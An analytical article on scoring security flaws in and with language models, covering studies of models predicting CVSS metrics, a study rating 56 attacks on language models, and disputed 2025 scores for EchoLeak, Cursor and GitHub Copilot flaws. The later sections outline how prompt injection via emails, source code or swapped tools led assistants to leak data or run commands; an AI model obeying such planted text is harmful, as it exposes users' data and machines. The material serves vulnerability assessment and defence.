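*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3) on more than 31,000 CVE records, the public entries for known flaws. Stronger models have since overtaken all six. Each prompt gave the written description of a flaw and two worked examples, and the model chose a value for each of the eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics. The researchers counted how often these choices matched the values in the record.

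Raw accuracy can be misleading when most flaws have the same value. About 84% of the records list Attack Complexity as Low, so a program that always answered Low would be right about 84% of the time. The table compares this kind of baseline with GPT-5, the most accurate model on every metric except Attack Vector. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how far GPT-5 reduced the baseline's errors.

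| Metric | GPT-5 accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% | 65% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% | 56% |
| Attack Vector | 88.0% | 72.7% | 56% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% | 47% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% | 44% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% | 27% |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% | 5% |

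GPT-5 beat the baseline on Attack Complexity by less than one percentage point, and the other five models scored below it, at 78% to 82%. The next smallest gain was on Scope. Both metrics caused problems in the email case, and human analysts disagree about them too.

GPT-5's accuracy averages 79% across the eight metrics, but its scores may be right less often because each score depends on all eight. If its errors on different metrics were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right only about 15% of the time. The true figure is likely higher because errors probably cluster on poorly described flaws.

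The six models also tended to fail on the same records. All of them missed the recorded Availability value on 28.7% of records. If each model had erred independently at its own rate, this would have happened on about 0.4%. GPT-5 missed 32% in total, so every other model also missed roughly nine in ten of the records that GPT-5 got wrong. (The paper gives a similar figure of 17.9% for Attack Complexity, which can't be right as stated, since GPT-5 erred on only 15.3% of records.)

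Combining the models improved accuracy very little. The researchers trained classifiers on the six models' answers and on how much those answers agreed, then chose the best classifier for each metric. On held-out records, these classifiers averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. Accuracy rose most for Scope, by 3.1 points, and rose by 0.2 points for Attack Complexity. Because the classifiers learned from recorded scores, some of the gain may reflect how organizations usually fill in a metric rather than better judgement about the flaw.

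Jafarikhah and colleagues think the shared errors arise because descriptions leave out details such as the access an attacker needs. That is plausible, but scores were no better for descriptions that were longer or that named more products and companies.

### Prompts, bug reports and arithmetic

Better prompts could help, and Marchiori and others compared several prompting strategies in April 2025. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) report in *Narratives Mislead* that even the best model in that comparison was right less than half the time on Privileges Required and Availability. Methods that turn each description into a list of numbers and learn from scored examples did better than the language models on the three impact metrics, so combining the two approaches might work better.

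The prompts in the April study included CVE numbers. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added these numbers to their own prompts for 1,000 records, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the published vector instead of working it out. The April figures may therefore overstate how well the models would score a new flaw.

Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people who find flaws in AI software. These reports are much longer than CVE descriptions and include the finder's account of the possible damage. For each report, the finder and the software vendor had agreed on a CVSS vector. The researchers varied the prompt by adding a worked example, instructions to reason step by step, or both. The best combination of model and prompt gave the right severity band for 49.6% of reports, while always answering Medium would have scored 39.2%.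 GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 44.6% to 49.6% across prompts. After extra training on other scored reports, a small model reached 56.3%, but the researchers chose its training settings using the same 240 reports, so they treat that figure as an upper limit.

The models' errors tended to be overestimates. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and one did so for 91%. Each model given a worked example correctly rated at most one of the 25 Low-severity reports.

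To find out why, Feng and colleagues studied the models' reasoning on four reports. The models often treated possible damage as demonstrated damage. They also assumed the worst when a report left facts out, and they took severe damage as a sign that Scope had changed. The researchers checked for this last error using one of FIRST's own examples, a flaw in Microsoft Word, and all eight models answered Changed when FIRST's answer is Unchanged. Four reports are too few to show how common each error is, but the same errors seem likely with language-model attacks. A description of a jailbreak usually covers what someone could do with the output in much more detail than what anyone has done.

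Models can also choose a vector and then get the score wrong. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model's score followed from its own vector in only 3.4% of cases, and its severity label matched its score in only 37%. Calculating the severity from the vector raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, although a simple method based on word counts reached 65.3% on the same flaws. Feng and colleagues found scoring errors in larger models too, with DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama 3.1 model giving 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. These errors can be avoided by having the model choose the metrics and ordinary software apply the formula.

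### Inconsistent answer keys

All these studies grade models against recorded scores, which are inconsistent. Many organizations assign the scores in CVE records, and analysts often disagree even about common flaws. Jafarikhah and colleagues treat the recorded values as correct, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with the record. If 15% of the recorded values for a metric were wrong, a perfect rater would score 85%, and a model that had learned the organizations' habits, including their mistakes, could score higher.

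Feng and colleagues compared the Huntr and NVD scores for four of their reports and found that three differed. The largest gap was for software that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password, which Huntr scored at 8.1 and NVD at 3.5. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the original report at 6.1 because it reasoned that an attacker could use the new address to reset the password and take over the account. The report never claimed this. The model's score was 2.6 points too high if NVD's is correct and 2.0 points too low if Huntr's is, though Huntr's score also seems to assume a takeover.

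An unreliable answer key also makes the shared errors harder to interpret. When six models all disagree with a recorded value, the description may lack a crucial fact, the models may share a bias, or the recorded value may be wrong. Accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right. Feng and colleagues point out that no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree about the same report, so nobody can tell how much of a 50% failure rate is due to the models. However, random mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to explain a consistent bias, such as the failure to recognize Low reports.

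### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

Most attacks on language models have no published scores to compare with. Mansour Bahar and Wazan therefore set out to produce some, in a study that appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2025. They took eight attacks from each of seven classes:

- white-box jailbreaks, where the attacker has full access to the model's internals
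- black-box jailbreaks, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs
- prompt injection
- evasion, where small changes to a text cause a model to misclassify it
- model extraction, which in this study mostly means recovering training data or personal information
- model inference, which reveals whether particular data was used in training
- poisoning, including hidden triggers planted during training

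GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI each rated every attack under CVSS 3.1, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. For each factor, the researchers averaged the three answers and rounded the result. They also read the models' reasoning and challenged answers they thought were mistaken. They chose models over human experts, arguing that experts might need months or years to score so many attacks under four systems and could introduce their own biases.

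The OWASP ratings omit one of the official method's 16 factors, loss of accountability, and use a scale of 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9.

The approach was first tested on nine ordinary flaws with existing CVSS and SSVC ratings. The combined CVSS ratings matched NVD's on 66 of 68 metric values, or 97%. In the much larger test by Jafarikhah and colleagues, GPT-4o matched only about 73% of values when given just the description. The nine flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may well have been trained on NVD's vectors, which could explain the high match. The SSVC ratings, which are less widely published, matched on 27 of 36 values, or 75%, and only one of the nine flaws matched completely.

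Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the few differences mainly to changes in technology since the original assessments. This could explain why the models no longer counted an old flaw as actively exploited, but it doesn't explain one of the two CVSS mismatches. In that case, NVD rated the privileges an attacker needs as high and the models rated them as none, which raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The check included no attacks on language models and did not test DREAD or the OWASP method.

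### Which factors varied

Mansour Bahar and Wazan judged each factor by how much it varied among the eight attacks in a class. They used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numeric factors and entropy for factors with named values. Entropy is 0 when every attack has the same value and 1 when two values split the attacks evenly.

Most factors varied little. The combined Attack Vector rating was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and the exception was a poisoning attack. Privileges Required and User Interaction were usually None. According to the paper's text, 53 of the 56 attacks were rated in SSVC as having a public proof of concept but no known active use. The paper's printed ratings show 52, plus three attacks in active use and one with no proof of concept.

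In DREAD, damage, exploitability, affected users and discoverability mostly had coefficients of variation of around 10% within a class. Damage ratings were nearly always 7, 8 or 9. Reproducibility varied more. The paper highlights a coefficient of 21.06% for prompt injection, but this appears to be an error. The eight ratings (9, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 6) have a standard deviation of 1.17, not the printed 1.66, which gives a coefficient of 14.8%.

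Similarly, the OWASP ratings for attackers' skill, motive and opportunity stayed within a narrow range, as did those for the four factors covering how easily people can find, exploit and detect the flaw. According to the authors, OWASP ratings vary somewhat more than CVSS ratings because the OWASP scale has more steps.

The coefficient of variation is a poor way to compare the spread of ratings across factors. It divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a factor that barely applies can have a high coefficient simply because its ratings are low. Among white-box jailbreaks, OWASP's availability ratings had a standard deviation of 1.12 and a mean of only 2, which gives a coefficient of 56%. DREAD's reproducibility ratings for the same attacks had a larger standard deviation, 1.32, but a coefficient of only 18% because their mean was higher.

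Attack Complexity varied the most of the CVSS metrics, with combined ratings of High for 27 attacks and Low for 29, and the authors consider it suitable for telling attacks apart. But much of this variation may be noise. Attack Complexity was the metric on which most models did worse than a fixed guess in the test on ordinary flaws, and the three models disagreed about it for 13 of the 24 jailbreaks and prompt injections.

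### How the authors corrected the models

A model can easily misread the definition of a rating factor. GPT-4o gave one jailbreak 8 out of 10 for discoverability because it interpreted the factor as how well researchers knew about the attack. When told that it meant how easily someone could find the flaw, GPT-4o changed the score to 5. When scoring black-box jailbreaks, Llama 3.2 chose Required for User Interaction because the attacker has to interact with the model. It switched to None when told that CVSS counts only people other than the attacker. Its ratings for all eight white-box jailbreaks, which it had scored earlier, are still Required, so the correction may not have been applied to them.

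Other interventions went beyond explaining a definition. When GPT-4o rated white-box jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality, the authors asked whether the attacks also targeted integrity, given that they manipulate the model's internal calculations. GPT-4o then changed its answer. The question clearly suggested the answer the authors wanted, and whether a jailbreak affects integrity is one of the most disputable judgements in the exercise.

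When GPT-4o at first gave two white-box jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, the authors asked for objective and distinct evaluations, and it changed three factors by one point each. Llama 3.2 also gave three black-box jailbreaks identical DREAD ratings, but the authors let those stand because the attacks were similar. The study's main finding concerns how much ratings vary, so asking a model to make them different interferes with what the study measures.

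Perplexity AI's ratings of white-box jailbreaks contradicted each other, with the effect on confidentiality rated None under CVSS but between 5 and 8 out of 10 under OWASP. Mansour Bahar and Wazan acknowledge that a model can rate the same attack differently in separate conversations. They did not correct this discrepancy and relied on averaging to reduce its effect.

### Disagreement hidden by averaging

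The low variation suggests that the ratings distinguish poorly between attacks, but it does not show whether the raters agreed. The preprint's appendix lists each model's answers separately, so readers can check agreement on the 16 jailbreaks and eight prompt injections.

All three models gave the same CVSS severity band to only three of these 24 attacks. When the models are compared two at a time, the bands matched in 27 of 72 comparisons, or 38%. Pairs drawn at random from the same pool of ratings would match about 45% of the time. The chance-corrected agreement coefficient is about −0.13, so the models agreed no better than chance, even after researchers had corrected some of the models' answers.

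This is partly because each model consistently favored certain values. For all 24 attacks, Llama 3.2 rated Scope as Changed and Perplexity AI rated it as Unchanged, so GPT-4o's vote always decided the combined Scope rating. Perplexity AI also gave all 24 attacks the same values on every metric except Attack Complexity, so its scores were all either 5.9 or 7.5.

Averaging made some of these disagreements look like consensus. The combined Confidentiality rating is Low for all 16 jailbreaks, so the study's measure, entropy, is zero for this metric within both classes. But none of the 48 individual ratings is Low. For every jailbreak, some models rated Confidentiality High and the others None, the two ends of the scale.

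The combined scores can also be hard to interpret, as these examples show.

| Attack, as numbered in the preprint | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | Perplexity AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak 5 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Black-box jailbreak 7 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Prompt injection 1 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Prompt injection 3 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Prompt injection 5 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

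White-box jailbreak 5 has a higher combined score than any of the three models gave it. This happened because the combined score was calculated from averaged metrics, not from averaged final scores, and the averaged metrics formed a more severe vector than any of the three originals. The three models rated prompt injection 5 Medium, Critical and High, and its combined rating was Critical.

The authors did not apply their averaging rule consistently. Each of the three models gave the same vector to the first and third prompt injections, but the combined Confidentiality rating is None for one and Low for the other, so their scores differ by 0.7. Attack Vector seems to have followed a different rule. For six of the 24 attacks, one model chose Local and two chose Network, and the combined rating was always Network, as in a majority vote. This helps explain why Attack Vector looks so uniform in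 the results.

One paper in the study, on leaks of personal data, appears under both model extraction and model inference, so the models rated it twice. The combined DREAD, CVSS and SSVC ratings were the same both times. Under OWASP, five of the 15 factors changed by one point, which raised the overall rating from High to Critical. The two sets of ratings may reflect different parts of the paper, so this is only weak evidence about repeatability, but it does show that small changes in factor scores can change the overall rating.

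### Errors in the printed scores

Some of the preprint's CVSS scores don't match the vectors printed beside them. For black-box jailbreaks 4 and 5, the vector has Scope Changed, Confidentiality Low and no effect on Integrity or Availability. That vector scores 5.8 (1.08 times the sum of Impact, 1.44, and Exploitability, 3.89, rounded up to one decimal place), but the preprint gives 7.2. The mistake is probably in the vector. For both attacks, the three models rated Integrity as None, Low and High, which average to Low, and changing Integrity to Low in the vector gives 7.2.

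The score for black-box jailbreak 6 is harder to explain. The preprint gives 5.4 (Medium), but the vector in its main text scores 3.7 (Low). The vector in the appendix instead has Integrity Low, which gives 4.8. A score of 5.4 would also require Scope to be Changed, but it is Unchanged in both vectors.

The individual ratings contain similar errors. Seven of Llama 3.2's eight scores for black-box jailbreaks are too low for their vectors, which puts each in the wrong severity band. Five are listed as 8.2 (High) when the formula gives 9.3 (Critical), and two as 6.5 (Medium) when it gives 7.1 (High). If the model calculated the scores itself, these errors are consistent with what other researchers have found.

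All these errors are in the preprint, and the journal version may correct them. They matter most to anyone who wants to reuse the scores. The conclusion about low variation depends on the factor ratings, so the wrong totals don't overturn it.

### Whether similar ratings are a fault

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are limited when applied to attacks on language models, and the abstract of the journal version repeats this. Similar ratings would support that conclusion only if the attacks differed in seriousness. The study doesn't measure seriousness independently, and attacks of one class may be similarly serious. Eight black-box jailbreaks that all use ordinary messages to get a chatbot to produce forbidden text should probably receive the same Attack Vector rating and similar impact ratings. A factor that is constant within a class can still separate one class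 from another. Confidentiality, for example, is High for all eight extraction attacks and None for all eight evasion attacks.

The choice of attacks also made the ratings less varied. The attacks came from research papers, which normally demonstrate the attack they describe, so nearly all of them were bound to have a proof of concept. Many target models that people reach over the internet, so Network is the natural choice for Attack Vector. A sample that included attacks seen only in criminal use, or attacks that require access to a company's own computers, might have received more varied ratings on the same scales.

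The raters are another possible cause. Models that almost never recognize a Low flaw will place nearly all attacks in the upper part of any scale. None of the 72 individual CVSS scores for the jailbreaks and prompt injections was below 5.9. Perplexity AI's near-identical vectors may likewise be due more to Perplexity AI than to CVSS. To separate the two causes, researchers would need human experts to score the same attacks, or the same models to score a comparable set of ordinary flaws.

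The CVE records that Jafarikhah and colleagues used allow a rough comparison between ordinary flaws and attacks on language models. About 73% of the records list Attack Vector as Network, against 98% of the attacks, so this metric seems less informative for the attacks. The reverse seems true of Attack Complexity, which is rated Low for about 84% of the records and 52% of the attacks.

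## Published scores for flaws in language-model products

Unlike most of the research attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan studied, a flaw in a product already in use may get a CVE record, usually with a CVSS score. Sometimes two organizations score the same flaw, so their judgements can be compared.

Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE records. Microsoft issues them for its own products, and GitHub issues them for many of the software projects it hosts. The authority can include its own score in the record, and NVD can publish a second one. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds SSVC judgements to many records. Anyone else, including the person who found the flaw, can calculate a score, but it enters the record only if one of these bodies adopts it.

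The table lists CVSS 3.1 scores for eight flaws published in 2025, with each metric's value shortened to its first letter. Under AV, N means Network and L means Local. For the other metrics, N means None and L means Low.

| Product and record | Scorer | AV | AC | PR | UI | S | C | I | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, "EchoLeak" (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft | N | L | N | N | C | H | L | N | 9.3 |
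| | NVD | N | L | N | N | U | H | N | N | 7.5 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-59252) | Microsoft | N | L | N | N | C | H | L | N | 9.3 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business Chat (CVE-2025-53787) | Microsoft | N | L | N | N | U | H | N | N | 7.5 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio (CVE-2025-53773) | Microsoft | L | L | N | R | U | H | H | H | 7.8 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code (CVE-2025-62453) | Microsoft | L | L | L | R | U | N | H | N | 5.0 |
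| Cursor, settings file (CVE-2025-54135) | GitHub | N | H | L | N | C | H | H | H | 8.6 |
| | NVD | N | L | N | N | U | H | H | H | 9.8 |
| Cursor, swapped tool (CVE-2025-54136) | GitHub | N | L | H | N | U | H | H | H | 7.2 |
| | NVD | N | L | L | N | U | H | H | H | 8.8 |
| LangChain (CVE-2025-68664) | GitHub | N | L | N | N | C | H | L | N | 9.3 |
| | NVD (probable values, inferred from the score) | N | L | N | N | U | H | L | N | 8.2 |

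Prompt injection clearly played a part in three of these flaws: EchoLeak, the Cursor settings-file flaw and CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot. The other Cursor flaw let an attacker misuse an agent's tool settings. The LangChain flaw is a more traditional bug in a framework for building language-model applications.

The causes of the remaining three are unclear because the public descriptions give so little detail. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) reproduces a one-sentence summary that attributes the flaw to "improper validation of generative ai output" but doesn't explain what the output did. The Business Chat entry, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), has no summary.

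Even clear cases can be hard to find. Microsoft's description of the GitHub Copilot flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) mentions only command injection. *CVE-2025-53773*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the attacker puts malicious prompts in source code. Microsoft and GitHub classified all three clear cases under weaknesses other than prompt injection, so GCVE's list of 19 prompt injection vulnerabilities omits at least these three.

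### EchoLeak, metric by metric

EchoLeak closely resembles the hypothetical email case. An attacker emails hostile instructions to someone who uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the user's work data. According to a social media post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, the email can sit unread until a routine question makes Copilot retrieve it. Copilot can then disclose private information to the attacker.

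The full record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains both vectors. Neither organization explains its choices there, so the last column of this table gives a likely reason for each choice.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | The attacker can send the email from anywhere |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | Variation in Copilot's answers is not a serious obstacle |
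| Privileges Required | None | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User Interaction | None | None | An ordinary question to Copilot doesn't count |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | They disagree on whether the data belongs to a separate system |
| Confidentiality | High | High | Private information leaks |
| Integrity | Low | None | They disagree on whether the attacker corrupts anything |
| Availability | None | None | The service keeps running |

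Exploitability is 3.89 in both vectors, so the gap comes from Scope and Integrity. Microsoft's choices give an ISS of 1 − (0.44 × 0.78), or 0.657, and an Impact of 4.72. Adding Exploitability and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3 (Critical). NVD's choices give an ISS of 0.56 and an Impact of 3.60. Adding Exploitability gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5 (High).

Changing only Scope in NVD's vector raises the score to 8.6, and changing only Integrity raises it to 8.2. The score reaches Critical only with both changes.

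Microsoft seems to have treated Copilot as the vulnerable component and the user's data as outside it, with its own access rules, as Rater A did in the email case. NVD seems to have treated Copilot and the data it serves as one system, as Rater B did, and its vector is identical to Rater B's.

The Integrity disagreement may have a simpler cause. NVD bases its vectors on publicly available information, as explained on pages such as its *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), and the public description for this flaw is a single sentence that mentions only disclosure. Microsoft can inspect the product and may know of minor tampering that it left out of the description. It may also have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answers as a loss of integrity.

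Microsoft and NVD both set User Interaction to None, but they could both be wrong. If they had chosen Required, as FIRST does for stored cross-site scripting, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 (High) and NVD's 6.5 (Medium).

CISA changed its SSVC rating of the flaw's technical impact within days. According to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA first rated it "partial" on June 11, 2025. The rating in the current record is "total", with a decision date of June 14. CISA may have learned more about the attack or simply reconsidered.

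Microsoft's full vector also includes three optional "temporal" values, which lower the score. They record that nobody had demonstrated working attack code, that an official fix existed and that the flaw was confirmed. The second Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw has the same full vector, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows an adjusted score of 8.1 for it. The same adjustment would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.1 (High), but its record displays only the 9.3.

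### Similar flaws in two coding assistants

The GitHub Copilot flaw and the Cursor settings-file flaw work in much the same way. In each, hostile text causes a coding assistant to write to a settings file without the developer's approval, and the attacker can then run commands on the developer's computer. The raters agreed that the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High, but differed on how hard the attack is and how far the damage reaches.

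For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft set the attack vector to Local and user interaction to Required, so the score is 7.8. The malicious PDF in Acrobat has the same published score and raises the same question about where an attack begins. For Cursor, both GitHub and NVD chose Network and None. If NVD had interpreted these two metrics as Microsoft did, it would have scored Cursor 7.8 instead of 9.8. The products differ, so their scores need not be identical, but the public descriptions don't explain a two-point gap.

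GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) shows that GitHub and NVD disagreed on three metrics for the Cursor flaw. GitHub rated Attack Complexity High, perhaps because the attack works only if certain settings files don't already exist. NVD rated it Low. GitHub rated Privileges Required Low, perhaps because the attacker needs access to a service that Cursor reads from, while NVD chose None. GitHub also rated Scope as Changed, which raises a score, and NVD rated it Unchanged.

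These differences partly cancel out. If GitHub had agreed with NVD about Scope, its score would have been 7.5, and the gap would have grown from 1.2 points to 2.3. Two final scores can therefore be fairly close even when the raters disagree about much of the attack.

GitHub's published score is also slightly wrong. The CVE record lists 8.6, but GitHub's vector gives 8.5, which is the score NVD displays for it. *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported 8.6 when Aim Labs announced the flaw. Both scores fall in the same severity band.

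The score for the other Cursor flaw depends on how much privilege the attacker is judged to need. An attacker who can change files in a shared code repository waits for a colleague to approve a harmless tool, then replaces it with a malicious command. The vector in SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) shows that GitHub rated the required privileges as High, while cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) shows that NVD rated them as Low. FIRST reserves High for significant control, such as an administrator's, and permission to edit a shared project falls somewhere between that and an ordinary account's access. Rating the privileges as Low instead of High raises the score from 7.2 to 8.8, though both scores are in the High severity band.

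### LangChain and the direction of disagreement

The LangChain flaw let user-supplied data pass as one of the framework's own trusted objects. GitHub's vector for it, shown in Intruder's *CVE-2025-68664*, is the same as Microsoft's for EchoLeak. Changing Scope to Unchanged in that vector gives 8.2, which is NVD's score, so Scope probably explains this gap too.

The software company Red Hat also scored the flaw at 9.3, the same as GitHub, but the two scores may reflect different views of the damage. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes the result as arbitrary code execution, while the title in GCVE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) mentions only the extraction of secrets. If GitHub believed an attacker could run any code, it would normally choose High for all three impacts, and its score would be 10.0. Red Hat also says its scores can legitimately differ from others because the danger depends on the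 version and on how a vendor builds a component.

Four of the flaws here have scores from both a numbering authority and NVD. The two scores differ for all four flaws, and for three of them they fall in different severity bands. NVD scored EchoLeak and the LangChain flaw lower than the numbering authority did, and scored both Cursor flaws higher. These cases don't suggest that vendors and numbering authorities consistently understate severity, although a company that scores its own product has an obvious reason to.

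NVD chose Scope Unchanged for EchoLeak and both Cursor flaws, and probably for LangChain. This looks more like a settled policy than the near-random answers of the analysts Wunder and colleagues surveyed. Such a policy would make NVD's scores more repeatable, but NVD could still be drawing the boundary in the wrong place.

Four flaws are too few to show how often such disagreements occur. Well-known cases get more attention than routine ones, and a company that can fix a hosted service without customers having to do anything may never publish a record. On the other hand, NVD's analysts could see the first score before choosing their own, which should have made agreement more likely.

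### How databases display conflicting scores

Many people see these scores only on websites that copy them. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak as 9.3 (Critical) in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while the security company Intruder shows NVD's score of 7.5 (High). A team that uses only one of these sites would have no reason to suspect that the scores differ.

A site that copies a score can also credit it to the wrong source. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) labels Microsoft's score of 9.3 as NVD's primary rating and the only one available. A reader would mistake the vendor's rating of its own product for an independent one.

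The STAR Labs entry for Business Chat is inconsistent about Integrity. The base score is 7.5 and the vector lists Integrity as None, but the list of metrics beneath it gives Integrity as Low. The adjusted score of 7.1 matches the list, because an Integrity value of Low produces a base score of 8.2, which the temporal values reduce to 7.1. The printed vector would give an adjusted score of 6.5. The page may combine an old and a new version of Microsoft's assessment.

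### Fewer second scores since April 2026

The EchoLeak disagreement is visible only because NVD scored a flaw that Microsoft had already scored. In an April 15, 2026, announcement about NVD, NIST (2026) said it would "no longer routinely provide a separate severity score" when the numbering authority has supplied one, though anyone can request a second score by email.

The reason is the volume of CVE submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. NIST added details to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up.

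NIST now prioritizes certain flaws, including those in software that the federal government uses or that federal policy designates as critical, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. NIST also continues to prioritize flaws in the catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. It labels all other flaws "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate work. A flaw in a small company's AI agent could easily fall into this group, even if the agent has broad access to its users' accounts. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and accepts requests to analyze them.

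NVD had marked the GitHub Copilot flaw as analyzed by August 15, 2025, but the only score was Microsoft's. At least one flaw therefore lacked a second score even before the change, although NIST says it had previously scored every submitted flaw.

The new policy avoids duplicated work, and a second score based on a one-sentence description may be no better than the first. But without a second score, readers get no warning that the first was debatable, and researchers can't measure agreement between organizations. All eight flaws in the table predate the policy, so records from late 2026 may show less disagreement only because fewer flaws have two scores.

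### Jailbreaks and the limits of CVE records

A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot produce forbidden text usually gets no CVE record or CVSS score. The vendor of a hosted chatbot is normally the first to decide whether a report describes a security vulnerability, and large vendors handle this kind of jailbreak separately. According to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), AI flaws are hard to classify, report and fix partly because they involve probabilistic systems and fit poorly with traditional ideas of an attack.

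In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google employees Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain why the company excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it's unclear when two jailbreaks are the same. Jailbreaks may also have endless variants, so a complete fix may be impossible.

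Brown and Jaycox also say that when Google's staff can't reproduce a reported prompt injection or other AI attack, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred tries.

These are sound reasons for not paying a bounty, but they don't show that jailbreaks are harmless. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks have negative effects, and they planned research grants to develop objective ways to classify the impact of jailbreaks.

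### Vendors' own severity tables

Microsoft uses a separate classification for AI flaws. The following examples are from its current table, which has four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low.

| Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions for them | Critical if the victim need not act, Important if the victim must |
| Copying a confidential model through its responses | Critical |
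| Reconstructing training data | Important, Moderate or Low, depending on how confidential the data is |
| Extracting another user's confidential input | Important |
| Finding out whether a record was in confidential training data | Moderate |

For prompt injection, the table replaces the eight CVSS judgements, including Scope, with a short description and a question about user interaction. Raters still have some discretion because Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. They must also choose the right row, which isn't always obvious. For example, an attack that makes a model reveal another user's confidential input without any action by the victim could be rated Critical as prompt injection or Important as input extraction.

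Microsoft's severity levels don't always match its CVSS scores. It rated CVE-2025-59252 and the Business Chat flaw Critical, but their CVSS scores of 9.3 and 7.5 are Critical and High respectively. It rated CVE-2025-62453 Important, the second-highest level on its scale, although the flaw's CVSS score of 5.0 is Medium.

These levels can affect what a researcher earns. Under its December 2024 terms for Copilot, Microsoft offered bounties only for flaws that were Critical or Important and reproducible on the latest version.

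Microsoft does not rate harmful text on this scale. It classifies content problems only as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings", based on the depth of the model's response and whether the information is available elsewhere. To be in scope, output on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics must contain information that isn't readily available to the public. This is close to a test of capability gain, but the result is yes or no instead of a level.

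Google's AI bug bounty program bases payments on the result of an attack and the product affected. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems as content issues but covers attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data. A prompt injection therefore seems to qualify only if it leads to a covered result. Altering an account earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Gemini and up to $15,000 in a standard one. The payments reflect the product's importance to Google as well as the damage, so they aren't severity scores.

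OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty program for safety problems in March 2026. It accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, if the behavior can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. The email attack that works on six messages in ten would qualify. An attack that works on four in ten would be excluded, even though an attacker who sent three messages would succeed at least once about 78% of the time, assuming independent attempts. A reproducibility threshold makes reports easier to check but can exclude attacks that are practical to repeat.

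OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks and won't pay for results such as rude language or easily searchable information. The company runs private campaigns for certain kinds of harm, including biological risks, so the exclusion doesn't mean it considers every jailbreak trivial.

### Separate tables and lost comparability

The case for separate tables is that technical flaws and harmful outputs cause different kinds of damage. CVSS suits EchoLeak reasonably well because private data leaves a system that should have protected it. Raters may disagree about the boundary, but the boundary is something CVSS is supposed to measure. When a chatbot gives someone instructions for a crime, the CVSS base metrics don't cover the harm to the victim, so a score based on integrity would barely reflect that harm.

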